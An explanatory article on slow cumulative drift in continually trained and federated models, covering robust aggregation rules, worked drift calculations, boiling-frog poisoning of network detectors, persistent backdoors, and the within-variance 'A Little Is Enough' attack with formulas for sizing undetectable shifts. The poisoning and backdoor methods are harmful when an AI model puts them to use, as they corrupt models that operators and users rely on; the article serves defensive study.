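# Slow cumulative drift in continually trained models: how small pushes add up over many updates, and the defences against it

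## Training a model in rounds and checking each round

Slow cumulative drift affects machine-learning models that keep learning after their initial training. Such a model changes through many small updates, each based on data or computation from outside people or machines. The operator usually checks every batch of updates before applying it. These checks catch large pushes well, but a push too small to fail any of them may still move the model a long way if it keeps the same direction for hundreds or thousands of updates. Most of the research comes from distributed learning, where many computers train one model together, but the same concern arises for assistants that companies retrain on their users' behaviour.

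### One update round

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on some body of data. A computer calculates the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the error would grow if that parameter rose slightly. Moving the parameters against the gradient reduces the error.

In distributed training a central server spreads this calculation over many contributors, which may be machines in one data centre, hospitals, or people's phones. One cycle of the work is an update round. The server sends the current parameters to the contributors it has selected. Each contributor calculates a gradient on its own data, or takes several small training steps of its own, and sends back a proposed change. The server combines the proposals into a single change by some formula, the aggregation rule, and applies the result to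 the model. The next round starts from there. If wₜ stands for the parameters at round t, u₁ to uₙ for the proposed changes and F for the aggregation rule, then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · F(u₁, …, uₙ)

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets how far the model moves in response to one round.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the name federated learning for the version in which the data never leave the contributors' devices. The devices send only the proposed changes to the server, which averages them and gives more weight to contributors with more data. Google, Apple and Meta all run such systems, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese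 language model for Google's phone keyboard that was trained for 3,000 rounds in 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. About 8.5 million different phones contributed, so the average phone took part only two or three times. Federations of institutions are much smaller. *From Pilots to Production* (2026), for example, describes the training of a large language model across three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

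### Why honest updates differ

Suppose a model has only two parameters, its guesses at how many minutes late a morning bus and an evening bus run. Both guesses start at 0. Seven commuters contribute, each with notes on a few days' delays. If the error is half the squared difference between guess and observation, the gradient is the guess minus the average observed delay. An honest commuter's proposed change is the average delay in their notes minus the current guess. The first commuter noted morning delays of 1.0, 2.3 and 3.0 minutes, so proposes raising the morning guess by 2.1. The sixth happened to travel on worse mornings and proposes raising it by 6.4. The six honest commuters' proposals average 4.0 for the morning and 2.0 for the evening. With a learning rate of 0.1, a round using only their proposals would move the model from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.2).

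These random differences between honest updates, which come from sampling different data, are called gradient noise. The noise shrinks slowly as each contributor uses more data. Averaging over a batch of examples divides the spread by the square root of the batch's size, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) note in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, so halving the noise takes four times the data. Federated learning adds a difference that more data will not remove. McMahan and colleagues point out that, in general, a single user's data do not represent the whole population. For example, one commuter may board near the start of the route and another near the end. An operator who sees seven unequal proposals therefore cannot treat the differences alone as a sign of bad faith.

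### Malicious contributors

The seventh commuter has no notes and sends (−40, 30). Researchers call such a contributor Byzantine, a term from older work on faulty computer networks. A Byzantine contributor can send any list of numbers. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it also knows the aggregation rule and everyone else's proposals, and that it can collude with other malicious contributors. A broken machine that sends nonsense also counts as Byzantine.

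The usual measure of an attack's strength is δ, the fraction of contributors who are malicious; here δ is 1/7, or about 0.14. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) also assumes that the same contributors stay malicious throughout training. Some formulas below use the number of malicious contributors, f = δn, instead of δ.

Plain averaging gives no protection. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single malicious contributor can make the average equal any target. The contributor multiplies the target by n, subtracts the sum of everyone else's proposals, and sends the difference. In the bus example, the average of all seven proposals is (−2.3, 6.0), so the model would lower its guess for a bus that runs late.

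### The per-round checks

The defences here either shrink suspicious updates or replace the average with a formula that extreme values cannot dominate. The table lists the seven proposals, the length of each (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and a score that Krum, one of the rules, uses.

| Commuter | Morning | Evening | Length | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 20.05 |
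| 2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 12.17 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 7.04 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 10.90 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 29.11 |
| 7 (malicious) | −40 | 30 | 50 | 10,630 |

Norm clipping limits the length of each update. The server picks a limit M and replaces every update u with u / max(1, ‖u‖/M), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Updates no longer than M stay the same, and longer ones shrink to length M. With M = 7, the six honest proposals are unchanged, the malicious update (−40, 30) becomes (−5.6, 4.2), and the average of the seven is (2.6, 2.3). The malicious update keeps its direction and is still included in the average, but each of the n contributors can now add a vector of length at most M/n to the average, which is 1 in this case.

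Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping against an attack called boosting. The attacker trains a corrupted model and multiplies its update by roughly the number of contributors in the round, so that averaging replaces the shared model with the corrupted one. The shared model learned to recognise handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 contributors a round. One of the 30 was always an attacker who wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, nine in ten honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting the length to 3 held off the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits, but a limit of 5 did not stop it.

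*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) derives error rates for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which both treat each parameter separately. For the median, the server sorts the values proposed for a parameter and takes the middle one. The morning values are −40, 2.1, 3.0, 3.4, 4.2, 4.9 and 6.4, so their median is 3.4. The evening median is 2.0, and no commuter sent the pair (3.4, 2.0). For the trimmed mean, the server drops a fraction β of the values from each end and averages the rest. With β = 1/7, it drops −40 and 6.4 from the morning list and 1.2 and 30 from the evening list, and the averages are (3.5, 2.2). As long as malicious contributors are a minority, the median lies within the range of the honest values. So does the trimmed mean, if the server drops at least f values from each end.

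Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, is a form of distance screening: it favours the update that has the closest company. For each update the server finds the n − f − 2 nearest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them,

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates uⱼ nearest to uᵢ.

Krum then applies only the update with the lowest score. The score counts only near neighbours because, if it included the distances to all the updates, one malicious contributor could send an enormous update to drag the centre of the group away, and an accomplice could send exactly that displaced centre and have it selected. Krum's guarantee holds only if n is larger than 2f + 2. With seven commuters and f = 1, each score covers four neighbours, and commuter 3 has the lowest score, 7.04, so the result is (3.4, 1.8).

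Discarding six of the seven updates is wasteful, so a variant called MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 6, it would drop only commuter 7's update here and return exactly the average of the honest updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners clearly prefer MultiKrum to Krum and gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

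Bulyan is designed to fix a weakness of Krum in large models, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) described in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. Honest updates differ a little in every parameter, and over a million parameters these differences add up to a total distance about a thousand times the typical difference in one. A malicious contributor can stay close to the honest updates in every other parameter and change a single one by that whole distance, and its total distance will still look ordinary. Bulyan therefore combines screening by distance with trimming by parameter. It needs at least 4f + 3 contributors to tolerate f malicious ones, so at least seven to tolerate one.

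*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes the procedure in two stages. First, the server runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the winner into a selection set, until the set holds n − 2f updates. In the commuter example, Krum makes five picks, choosing commuters 3, 5 and 2, then 1 and 4. In the last two picks, so few neighbours remain that scores tie, and Krum's rule for ties selects the lowest-numbered commuter. Then, for each parameter, the server averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median, which here means three values. The morning values 3.0, 3.4 and 4.2 average 3.5, and the evening values 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 average 1.5. If a tie had let commuter 7 into the set at the last pick, the second stage would still have discarded both of its values.

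| Aggregation rule | Result | Distance from the honest average (4.0, 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (−2.3, 6.0) | 7.5 |
| Norm clipping, M = 7, then averaging | (2.6, 2.3) | 1.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3.4, 2.0) | 0.6 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 1/7 | (3.5, 2.2) | 0.5 |
| Krum | (3.4, 1.8) | 0.6 |
| Bulyan | (3.5, 1.5) | 0.7 |

The last four could fall in a different order with other numbers, but such rules typically miss the honest average, because a rule that limits the influence of unusual values also limits that of honest ones, such as the sixth commuter's bad mornings. The loss can be serious even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on data in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. Under the median and Krum, the model learned the two most common classes but not the other eight, because gradients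 from rare classes always looked like outliers.

Krum also has to compare every pair of updates, which for 6,500 phones means about 21 million comparisons a round. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server can't compare individual updates. Sun and colleagues note that this makes poisoned updates harder to counter.

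All these checks were built to stop a few large bad updates, and they work against those. Baruch and colleagues observed that the defences that existed in 2019 assume an attacker must make a large change to at least one parameter to do harm. The checks' guarantees are relative to the spread of the honest updates. Bareilles and colleagues show that for any aggregation rule, some set of updates produces a squared error of at least f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance (the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean). For the seven commuters, that is one fifth of the honest variance. Later attacks exploit the fact that the checks use only the current round's updates. A contributor who has pushed the same way in each of the last thousand rounds is treated the same as one who has just joined.

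### The same loop in a deployed language model

Some companies now retrain a language model on its users' reactions in a cycle much like an update round. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes one such cycle. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interactions with the current model and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then calculates a change to all the model's parameters, tests the new version for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. There is noise here too, and the team needs large batches of interactions to see progress.

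The analogy is loose in one important respect, because the operator calculates every gradient itself and users supply only data and ratings. A malicious user cannot send (−40, 30) and instead has to find conversations or ratings from which the operator's own calculation will produce the desired push. The operator, in turn, has no ready-made list of one update per user to which it could apply Krum or a median. Still, bad data produce bad gradients, and Bareilles and colleagues cite work suggesting that attacks through data and attacks through gradients are equivalent in some settings. Federated learning is also moving towards calculating gradients on the server. In the new Google system that Daly and colleagues described in 2026, phones upload encrypted training data and programs in protected hardware on the server calculate the gradients, so a malicious phone, too, could manipulate only its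 data.

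## What cumulative drift is and how far it can go

Cumulative drift is the displacement of a model that builds up over many rounds from pushes that each pass the per-round check. An exact definition compares two runs of the same training, with the same starting parameters and the same honest data. Malicious contributors take part in one run and stay out of the other. If wₜ and vₜ are the parameters after t rounds with and without them, the displacement is

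Dₜ = wₜ − vₜ

and it counts as cumulative drift if every malicious proposal up to that point met the limits in force. The operator only ever has wₜ, so nobody can read Dₜ off the model directly.

### Other ways a model can move

Concept drift is change in the world that a model ought to follow. If roadworks delay the morning bus, honest commuters' notes change and the model's guess should rise. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) simulated such change by rotating images of handwritten digits a further 4 degrees at each of 15 steps. The accuracy of a digit recogniser that wasn't updated fell from 99% to 46%. Because concept drift changes the model whether or not anyone is attacking it, an operator can't treat every change as suspect.

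Client drift comes from honest contributors in federated learning. A phone that takes several training steps before reporting moves its copy of the model towards the parameters that suit its own data. The average of all the phones' parameters can differ from those that would suit everybody's data together.

Catastrophic forgetting can also happen without an attacker. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, describe it as a significant loss of earlier knowledge when a model trains on new tasks one after another. For example, an image classifier that learns to recognise cats and dogs and then trains only on ships and lorries may get worse at recognising cats and dogs.

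A single large poisoning enters training at one point, so an operator can look for it by comparing the model before and after each task. Slow drift may leave no unusual jump between successive versions for this comparison to find. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied the single-point case in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. They split a set of small photographs into five tasks of two classes each and corrupted the images of one task, for instance by blurring them. When the model trained on all ten classes together, the corruption did not harm the other classes. When it trained on the tasks in sequence, accuracy fell on classes from both earlier and later tasks.

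### Steady pushes and random pushes

Let bₜ be the change that malicious contributors make to the combined update in round t. If honest contributors proposed the same changes wherever the model stood, the drift after T rounds would be the learning rate times the sum b₁ + … + b_T. How long that sum is depends on how well the pushes agree in direction. Its squared length is

‖b₁ + … + b_T‖² = Σ ‖bₜ‖² + Σ bₛ · bₜ, where the second sum covers all pairs of different rounds.

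The product bₛ · bₜ is positive when two pushes point the same way, negative when they oppose each other and zero when they are at right angles. Suppose every push has length b. If all the pushes point the same way, each of the T² terms equals b², and the pushes add up to a length of b × T. If their directions are random and independent, the products for different rounds average out to zero. This leaves only the T terms of the first sum, so the typical length is b × √T.

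Suppose 10% of the contributors in every round are malicious, the server clips updates to length 1, and the learning rate is 1. Together, the malicious contributors can move the average by at most 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per round.

| Rounds | Total of steady pushes | Typical total of random pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Gradient noise, like the random pushes, grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If 90 of 100 contributors are honest and each honest update has a random part of length 1, the noise in the average is √90 / 100, or about 0.095. The malicious push is 0.1 per round, so in any one round it is about as large as the noise. After 1,000 rounds, the push has added up to 100 and the noise to about 3.

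Making the push smaller only delays this. If the push is b and the noise is s per round, their totals are equal after (s/b)² rounds, which is 100 rounds for a push a tenth as large as the noise. The push also doesn't have to go in the same direction every round. Malicious contributors who push one way in 55% of rounds and the opposite way in the other 45% still gain 0.01 a round on average, or 10 over 1,000 rounds.

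The pushes don't have to come from the same people every time. In a system like Google's keyboard training, where each phone takes part only a few times, an attacker would need a steady share of all the phones. A 10% share of 8.5 million phones is 850,000.

### How honest data pull the model back

The totals in the table would grow without limit, but in practice honest contributors respond to the model's current state. When a malicious commuter pushes the morning guess too high, the honest commuters next propose lowering it, and they propose larger reductions the further off it is.

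The simplest loss with this property is a bowl, ½μx², where x is the distance from the point that suits the honest data best. The number μ is the curvature. It sets how quickly the slope steepens as the model moves away. The honest gradient at distance x is μx, so with a steady push b the distance changes by

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η(b − μxₜ)

The model stops moving when the push and the pull are equal, at x = b/μ. Its loss there is ½μ(b/μ)² = b²/(2μ) higher than at the bottom of the bowl. With μ = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the model settles at x = 10, with an excess loss of 0.5.

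Starting from x = 0, the path is xₜ = (b/μ)(1 − (1 − ημ)ᵗ). With a learning rate of 1, the displacement is 0.96 after 10 rounds, 6.3 after 100, 9.5 after 300 and 10.0 after 1,000. In the early rounds, the displacement looks like it is growing without limit because the pull is still weak.

The final drift, b/μ, does not depend on the learning rate η. Cutting η from 1 to 0.01 makes the model take a hundred times as long to drift to 10, but it still drifts that far. The same cut does reduce random wobble. Random pushes of length 0.1 would typically leave the model 0.7 from the bottom at the higher rate and 0.07 at the lower one. A low learning rate can therefore make training look steadier without reducing the final drift. Lowering the clip limit or the share of malicious contributors does reduce the final drift, but Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule without memory can remove an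 error of this kind altogether.

Li and colleagues derived a bound of the same form for poisoned data. They assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. If a fraction α of the training data is poisoned, the best parameters for the mixture lie no further from the best parameters for clean data than

α‖g‖ / (ασₚ + (1 − α)σ_b)

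where g is the gradient of the poisoned data's loss at the clean optimum, and σₚ and σ_b are the minimum curvatures of the poisoned and clean losses. With α = 0.1, a gradient of length 1 and both curvatures at 0.01, the bound is 10, as in the example above.

### Directions that honest data leave free

A large model's curvature varies by direction. In some directions, even a small change to the parameters makes its answers worse, while in others the parameters can move far before there is a measurable difference on honest data. The next table varies only μ, with b = 0.1 and η = 1 held fixed.

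| Curvature μ | Final displacement | Displacement after 1,000 rounds | Excess loss after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 63 | 2.0 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 95 | 0.45 |
| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 0.05 |
| 0 | no limit | 100 | 0 |

The excess loss is largest in the middle of the table because the model hardly moves when the curvature is high, and its performance on honest data barely changes when the curvature is close to zero. In that second case, the model moves almost as far as it would with no pull. An excess loss of 0.5 would be easy to see in a language model, since the typical probability it gives to the correct next token would fall by about 40%, but an excess loss of 0.05 could pass for an ordinary fluctuation.

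The bus model shows how such free directions arise. Suppose it gains a third parameter, a guess for the Sunday bus. None of the six honest commuters takes that bus, so they have no notes on it and propose no change. The server clips updates to length 7, and the malicious commuter puts all 7 minutes into the Sunday guess every round. This raises the average of the seven proposals by 1 minute, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the guess rises by 0.1 minutes per round. After 1,000 rounds it has risen by 100 minutes. The same push on the morning guess would stall after 1.2 minutes, because the six honest commuters' downward proposals would by then cancel it.

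A coordinate-wise median would stop the Sunday push, since six of the seven values are zero. But in a large neural network, the honest values for a parameter are seldom exactly zero. Gradient noise scatters them even where the data don't consistently move the parameter in one direction, and a small push can fall within that scatter.

So drift is limited where honest data constrain the model, but it can become very large elsewhere. The honest data may not constrain the model's behaviour on rare inputs, or on inputs containing a signal that only an attacker would use. An operator can provide some of the missing constraint by pulling the model towards a saved checkpoint.

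A neural network's loss has many valleys, so the bowl is also too simple a picture. In a bowl the pull back keeps growing with distance, but on the way from one valley to another it grows, weakens and then reverses. A push stronger than the steepest slope on that path carries the model over the ridge. Gradients from honest contributors then pull it towards the bottom of the new valley, even if the malicious contributors leave.

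### Network detectors that learned from accepted traffic

Researchers encountered slow poisoning in network security well before federated learning existed. The target was a detector that monitored a backbone network for floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few combinations of measurements that account for most of the variation in a data set. The detector treated traffic that fitted those combinations as normal and raised an alarm when the part they didn't account for was large.

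In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied an attacker who plans to flood a network route and first sends junk traffic, called chaff, along it. The chaff makes traffic on that route more variable, so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. The attacker can add all the chaff in one week or build it up gradually. The gradual version is called the "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011, *Adversarial Machine Learning*).

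The detector retrained each week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding everything it had flagged. Discarding flagged traffic was a sensible precaution, but retraining still gave the detector a moving reference, a standard of comparison that changes over time. Chaff that passed one week helped define what was normal the next, so slightly more could pass then.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the fullest figures. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. To raise that to 50% in a single week, the attacker had to increase average traffic on the affected links by about 18%. An attacker who added traffic gradually reached 50% in three weeks with increases of 5% a week, and more than 70% with increases of 15% a week. With increases of 2% a week, the miss rate was above 50% after ten weeks.

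Increases of 5% a week compound to about 16% over three weeks, not much less than the 18% needed all at once, so gradual poisoning mainly helped the attacker avoid detection. The detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff at growth rates of 1%, 2% or 5% a week. At 15% a week it rejected much more at first, but after a month of poisoning it was also rejecting only about 5%.

These multi-week results come from simulated traffic whose normal pattern never changed. Nelson used simulated traffic because six months of real traffic varied so much that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without an attacker.

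*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence against such poisoning. As Nelson describes it, the ANTIDOTE detector measures spread with medians instead of variances, so a minority of extreme readings has less influence, and it sets its alarm threshold in a similarly robust way. After ten weeks of chaff growing at 1% or 2% a week, it still missed fewer than 20% of floods. At 5% and 15%, its miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the growing chaff became conspicuous and the detector discarded more of it. The miss rate kept rising only under the slowest attacks, though Nelson's curves suggest that it would eventually level off there too.

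Results on other systems were mixed. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) used the same idea to attack anomaly detection in network coordinate systems, which estimate the delays between computers. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reported that certain neural-network detectors for industrial control systems resisted poisoning when they trained online.

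### How much old data should count

For a simpler detector, we can calculate how much effort an attacker needs to cause drift. The detector stores the average of all the data points it has accepted, and it accepts a new point only if that point lies within a distance R of the average. The accepted region is a sphere, or a circle in two dimensions, centred on the average. To make the detector accept a target point far outside this region, an attacker can place a malicious point just inside the edge nearest the target, wait for the centre to move, and repeat.

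Nelson analysed this detector on the assumption that it never discards old data. If it starts with N points, the first malicious point moves the centre by R/(N + 1), the next by R/(N + 2), and so on. Each is worth less than the one before. To move the centre by a distance D, the attacker needs at least

M ≥ N(exp(D/R) − 1)

points. With N = 1,000, a shift of one radius takes about 1,700 points, a shift of five takes 147,000 and a shift of ten takes 22 million. Nelson counted this as good news for the defender but noted the price: a detector with so much accumulated data also adapts very slowly when legitimate traffic changes.

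Nelson's attacker controls all the data once the attack begins, which Nelson calls unrealistic. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov extended the analysis in 2010, making both the retraining policies and the attack more realistic.

Two small changes to the calculation show why those assumptions matter. Suppose first that the detector gives every new point a fixed weight of 1/1,000, so the influence of old data gradually fades. Each malicious point then moves the centre by R/1,000, however many came before it. Drift again grows linearly with the number of malicious points, and a shift of ten radii takes 10,000 points instead of 22 million.

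Now suppose that honest points keep arriving too, and that a fraction ν of all new points is malicious. Malicious points pull the centre outwards with average strength νR, and honest points pull it back with strength (1 − ν)x when it is a distance x from their average. The two balance at

x = Rν / (1 − ν)

With 10% malicious points, the centre stops after moving one ninth of a radius. It moves a full radius only when malicious points make up half the traffic. This is the result b/μ in another setting, and the limit holds only while the detector accepts the honest points. As the sphere moves, honest points on the far side begin to fall outside it. The detector discards them, which weakens the pull holding the sphere in place.

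### Whether clean training erases the change

If the malicious contributors stop, b becomes zero in the drift equation, and the displacement is multiplied by 1 − ημ each round. In the example with μ = 0.01 and η = 1, a displacement of 10 falls to 3.7 after 100 clean rounds and to 0.5 after 300. The displacement does not shrink where the curvature is zero.

Experiments on backdoors test this prediction in real networks. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Li and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning 10% of the training data once. They then updated each model up to 15 times on clean images that gradually changed in angle or colour. Triggers that had worked at least 99% of the time in the original models became steadily less effective,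 while accuracy on ordinary images held up.

Backdoors from the original training usually lasted longer than those introduced in a later update. Larger changes in the clean data made backdoors disappear faster. Backdoors also disappeared sooner once the share of poisoned data passed a certain point, contrary to what the theory for strongly convex losses would suggest.

The learning rate had the strongest effect. At a constant rate of 0.5, no backdoor survived the first clean update, but accuracy on the colour photographs fell from 92% to 60%. A schedule that rose to 0.5 and then fell erased most backdoors in one update and kept accuracy at 91%. According to the drift equation, a higher rate speeds up recovery once the push has ended but does not lower the level at which a continuing push settles.

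That limit matters because an attacker who relies on slow drift normally keeps contributing. Li and colleagues confirmed that a backdoor stays intact if the attacker can poison enough of the data in every update. Poisoning two or five updates instead of one also tended to make the backdoor last longer after the poisoning stopped, though not always.

Partial fading can make a backdoor harder to find. Neural Cleanse, a detection tool, gives a model an anomaly score and treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. Li and colleagues found that models with one common type of backdoor scored 3.13 on average when they were new and 1.00 after fine-tuning on clean data. The tool looks for a trigger that works almost every time, and a trigger that has partly faded no longer works that reliably.

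Guo and colleagues saw the same fading in continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks. Three existing backdoor attacks failed after two or three new tasks. But some parts of the network hardly changed as training went on. After the first task, they picked the 200 neurons that mattered most for it and 200 at random. Over four more tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and those of the random ones by 0.36. The important neurons changed less because different tasks relied on largely separate neurons.

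The "latent" attack by Guo and colleagues plants the trigger in those stable neurons during a single task, and the other tasks train normally. Across six continual-learning methods and three image datasets, it worked about 90% of the time on average, and never less than 82%. In a text classifier that learned ten tasks, a trigger consisting of a baseball player's name still worked 85% of the time after the tenth. When they put the trigger in random neurons instead, the attack began to fail at the second task.

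Some of the continual-learning methods may have helped the attacker. They reduce catastrophic forgetting by penalising changes to the parameters that earlier tasks relied on, and the penalty applies whether those parameters store legitimate knowledge or a backdoor.

The attacker in these experiments has far more power than a contributor whose updates must pass a check every round. The latent attack requires control over the training of one whole task, and a second version requires tampering with the code that calculates the loss. Guo and colleagues did not test whether many small pushes could place a trigger in the same stable neurons. But their measurements show that later clean training changes some parts of a trained network very little, so a change made there can last.

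## Poisoning that stays within normal variation

An attacker who wants to cause drift needs malicious updates that pass every per-round check. Gradient noise makes this possible because it causes honest updates to vary, and a check that accepts them must also accept malicious updates that are no further from the honest average. Poisoning that stays within this limit is a within-variance attack.

Baruch and colleagues introduced the best-known example in *A Little Is Enough*. If the honest values for one parameter have average μ and standard deviation σ, every malicious contributor sends

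μ + zσ

for that parameter, and does the same for all the others. The number z sets the size of the shift. In the bus example, the six honest proposals have a standard deviation of about 1.4 minutes in the morning and 0.6 in the evening. With z = 1, the malicious commuter would send (5.4, 2.6) instead of (−40, 30). The length of this update is 6.0, so it passes the clipping limit of 7. Its Krum score is 8.9, which is better than the scores of commuters 1, 2 and 6. Krum would still choose commuter 3, but the operator would have no reason to suspect commuter 7.

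The attacker can estimate μ and σ without seeing anyone else's updates. Malicious contributors have ordinary training data too, so they can base the estimate on the updates they would have sent if they were honest. This works when all contributors draw their data from the same source, which most of the defences also assume.

A standard deviation is never negative, so this shift raises every parameter above the honest average in every round. The pushes therefore add up across rounds, like the steady pushes described earlier. Karimireddy and colleagues call such attacks time-coupled.

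### How large the shift can be

The reasoning behind the largest safe z starts from the median. Suppose f of the n contributors are malicious and all send the same value for a parameter. That value becomes the median if enough honest values happen to lie beyond it. A majority takes ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ values (the brackets mean rounding down), so the attacker needs

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

honest values further out than the malicious one. A larger z leaves fewer honest values out there, and the largest safe z is the point at which about s of them remain.

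Baruch and colleagues assume that honest values follow a normal distribution. Φ(z) is the share of that distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the average. In their preprint, they take the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n. With n = 50 contributors, 24 of them malicious, s is 2, the fraction is 48/50 = 0.96, and z is 1.75.

The preprint divides by all n contributors, although the s values can come only from the n − f honest ones. According to a reviewer's comments, the version that Baruch and colleagues submitted to the NeurIPS conference uses (n − f − s)/(n − f). In the same example this fraction is 24/26, or 0.92, and z falls to about 1.4. The second formula fits the reasoning better because, on average, about two of the 26 honest values would lie further out than 1.4 standard deviations, which matches s = 2, while only about one would lie further out than 1.75.

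The experiments used larger shifts than either formula gives. They had 51 contributors, 12 of them malicious, so s is 14. The preprint's formula then gives a z of 0.60 and the later one gives 0.36, but the main tests used shifts of 1.5 and 1. So the attack caused its damage even though the malicious value would normally not have been the median.

### Why distance screening fails

Suppose a model has d parameters and the noise in each is independent, with variance σ². In one parameter, two honest updates differ by the difference of two random errors, whose square averages 2σ². Over all the parameters, their squared distance is therefore about

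2dσ²

A malicious update has no random error of its own, because it starts from the average. It differs from an honest update by the shift zσ and by that one honest update's noise, so the squared distance is about

dσ²(1 + z²)

For any z below 1, the squared distance between the malicious update and an honest one is less than 2dσ², the squared distance between two honest updates. At z = 0.5, for example, it is 1.25dσ². A rule that favours updates close to the others will therefore favour the malicious one.

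When a model has many parameters, every honest update lies far from the average, because the small errors add up to a distance of about σ√d, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in each parameter and d is the number of parameters. An attacker can replace this noise with a deliberate shift of the same length, and the poisoned update will look no more unusual than the rest.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* argued that a proof of convergence is not enough, because an attacker can make training converge to a bad model. Bulyan's trimming stage does not solve the problem of poisoning that stays within normal variation, because a shift spread thinly over all the parameters leaves no extreme values to remove.

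Krum has a further weakness because the malicious updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero. With 51 contributors, 12 of them malicious, each update's score sums the squared distances to its 37 nearest neighbours. For a malicious update, 11 of these neighbours are other malicious updates, which add nothing to the score. At z = 1 its score is therefore 26 × 2 = 52, in units of dσ², against 37 × 2 = 74 for an honest update. At z = 1.5 the malicious score rises to 84.5, so Krum should reject the update, but in the experiments Krum still selected it. Real gradient noise must therefore differ from the idealised noise assumed here, perhaps because errors in different parameters are correlated or because some honest updates are much noisier than others.

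The calculation depends on σ, so methods that make honest updates agree more closely, such as worker momentum, reduce the size of the shift an attacker can hide.

A within-variance attack is also detectable by some tests. If the noise is independent, honest updates scatter by only about σ along the direction of the shift, while the malicious updates lie zσ√d from the average. Total distance masks this gap because it includes the noise from every other direction. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for directions that reveal the attack. Its server finds the two directions in which a round's updates vary most, groups the updates by their density in that plane, and keeps the group nearest to the updates from a few contributors known to be honest.

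In tests with 20 to 50 contributors, of whom 10% or 60% were malicious, this method did better than the defences it was compared with. But it relies on malicious updates differing from honest ones more than honest ones differ from each other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that updates with small perturbations may stay in the honest group. Their proof of convergence for that case assumes a limit on how far such updates are from the known honest ones.

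### What the shift did to trained models

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on two image classifiers. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST, had about 80,000 parameters and reached 96.1% accuracy without an attack. The other classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, had about a million parameters and reached only 59.6%.

Baruch and colleagues first measured the harm from a shift applied by every contributor, with no defence on the server. A shift of half a standard deviation lowered accuracy to 89.0% on the digits and 28.4% on the photographs. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations lowered it to 77.8% and 17.5%. They attribute the difference between the two tasks to their difficulty. On an easy task, the honest contributors' updates soon point in a similar direction, so the standard deviation is small and the attacker can shift the updates only slightly.

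In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, about ten of the 51 contributors (20%) were malicious, and the shift was one standard deviation. The second column of the table gives the number of values each rule averages for a parameter, and the third gives the maximum number of those values that can be malicious.

| Aggregation rule | Values averaged | Most that can be malicious | Relative loss of accuracy | Accuracy left |
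|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 51 | 10 | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 31 | 10 | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 11 | 10 | 52% | 29% |
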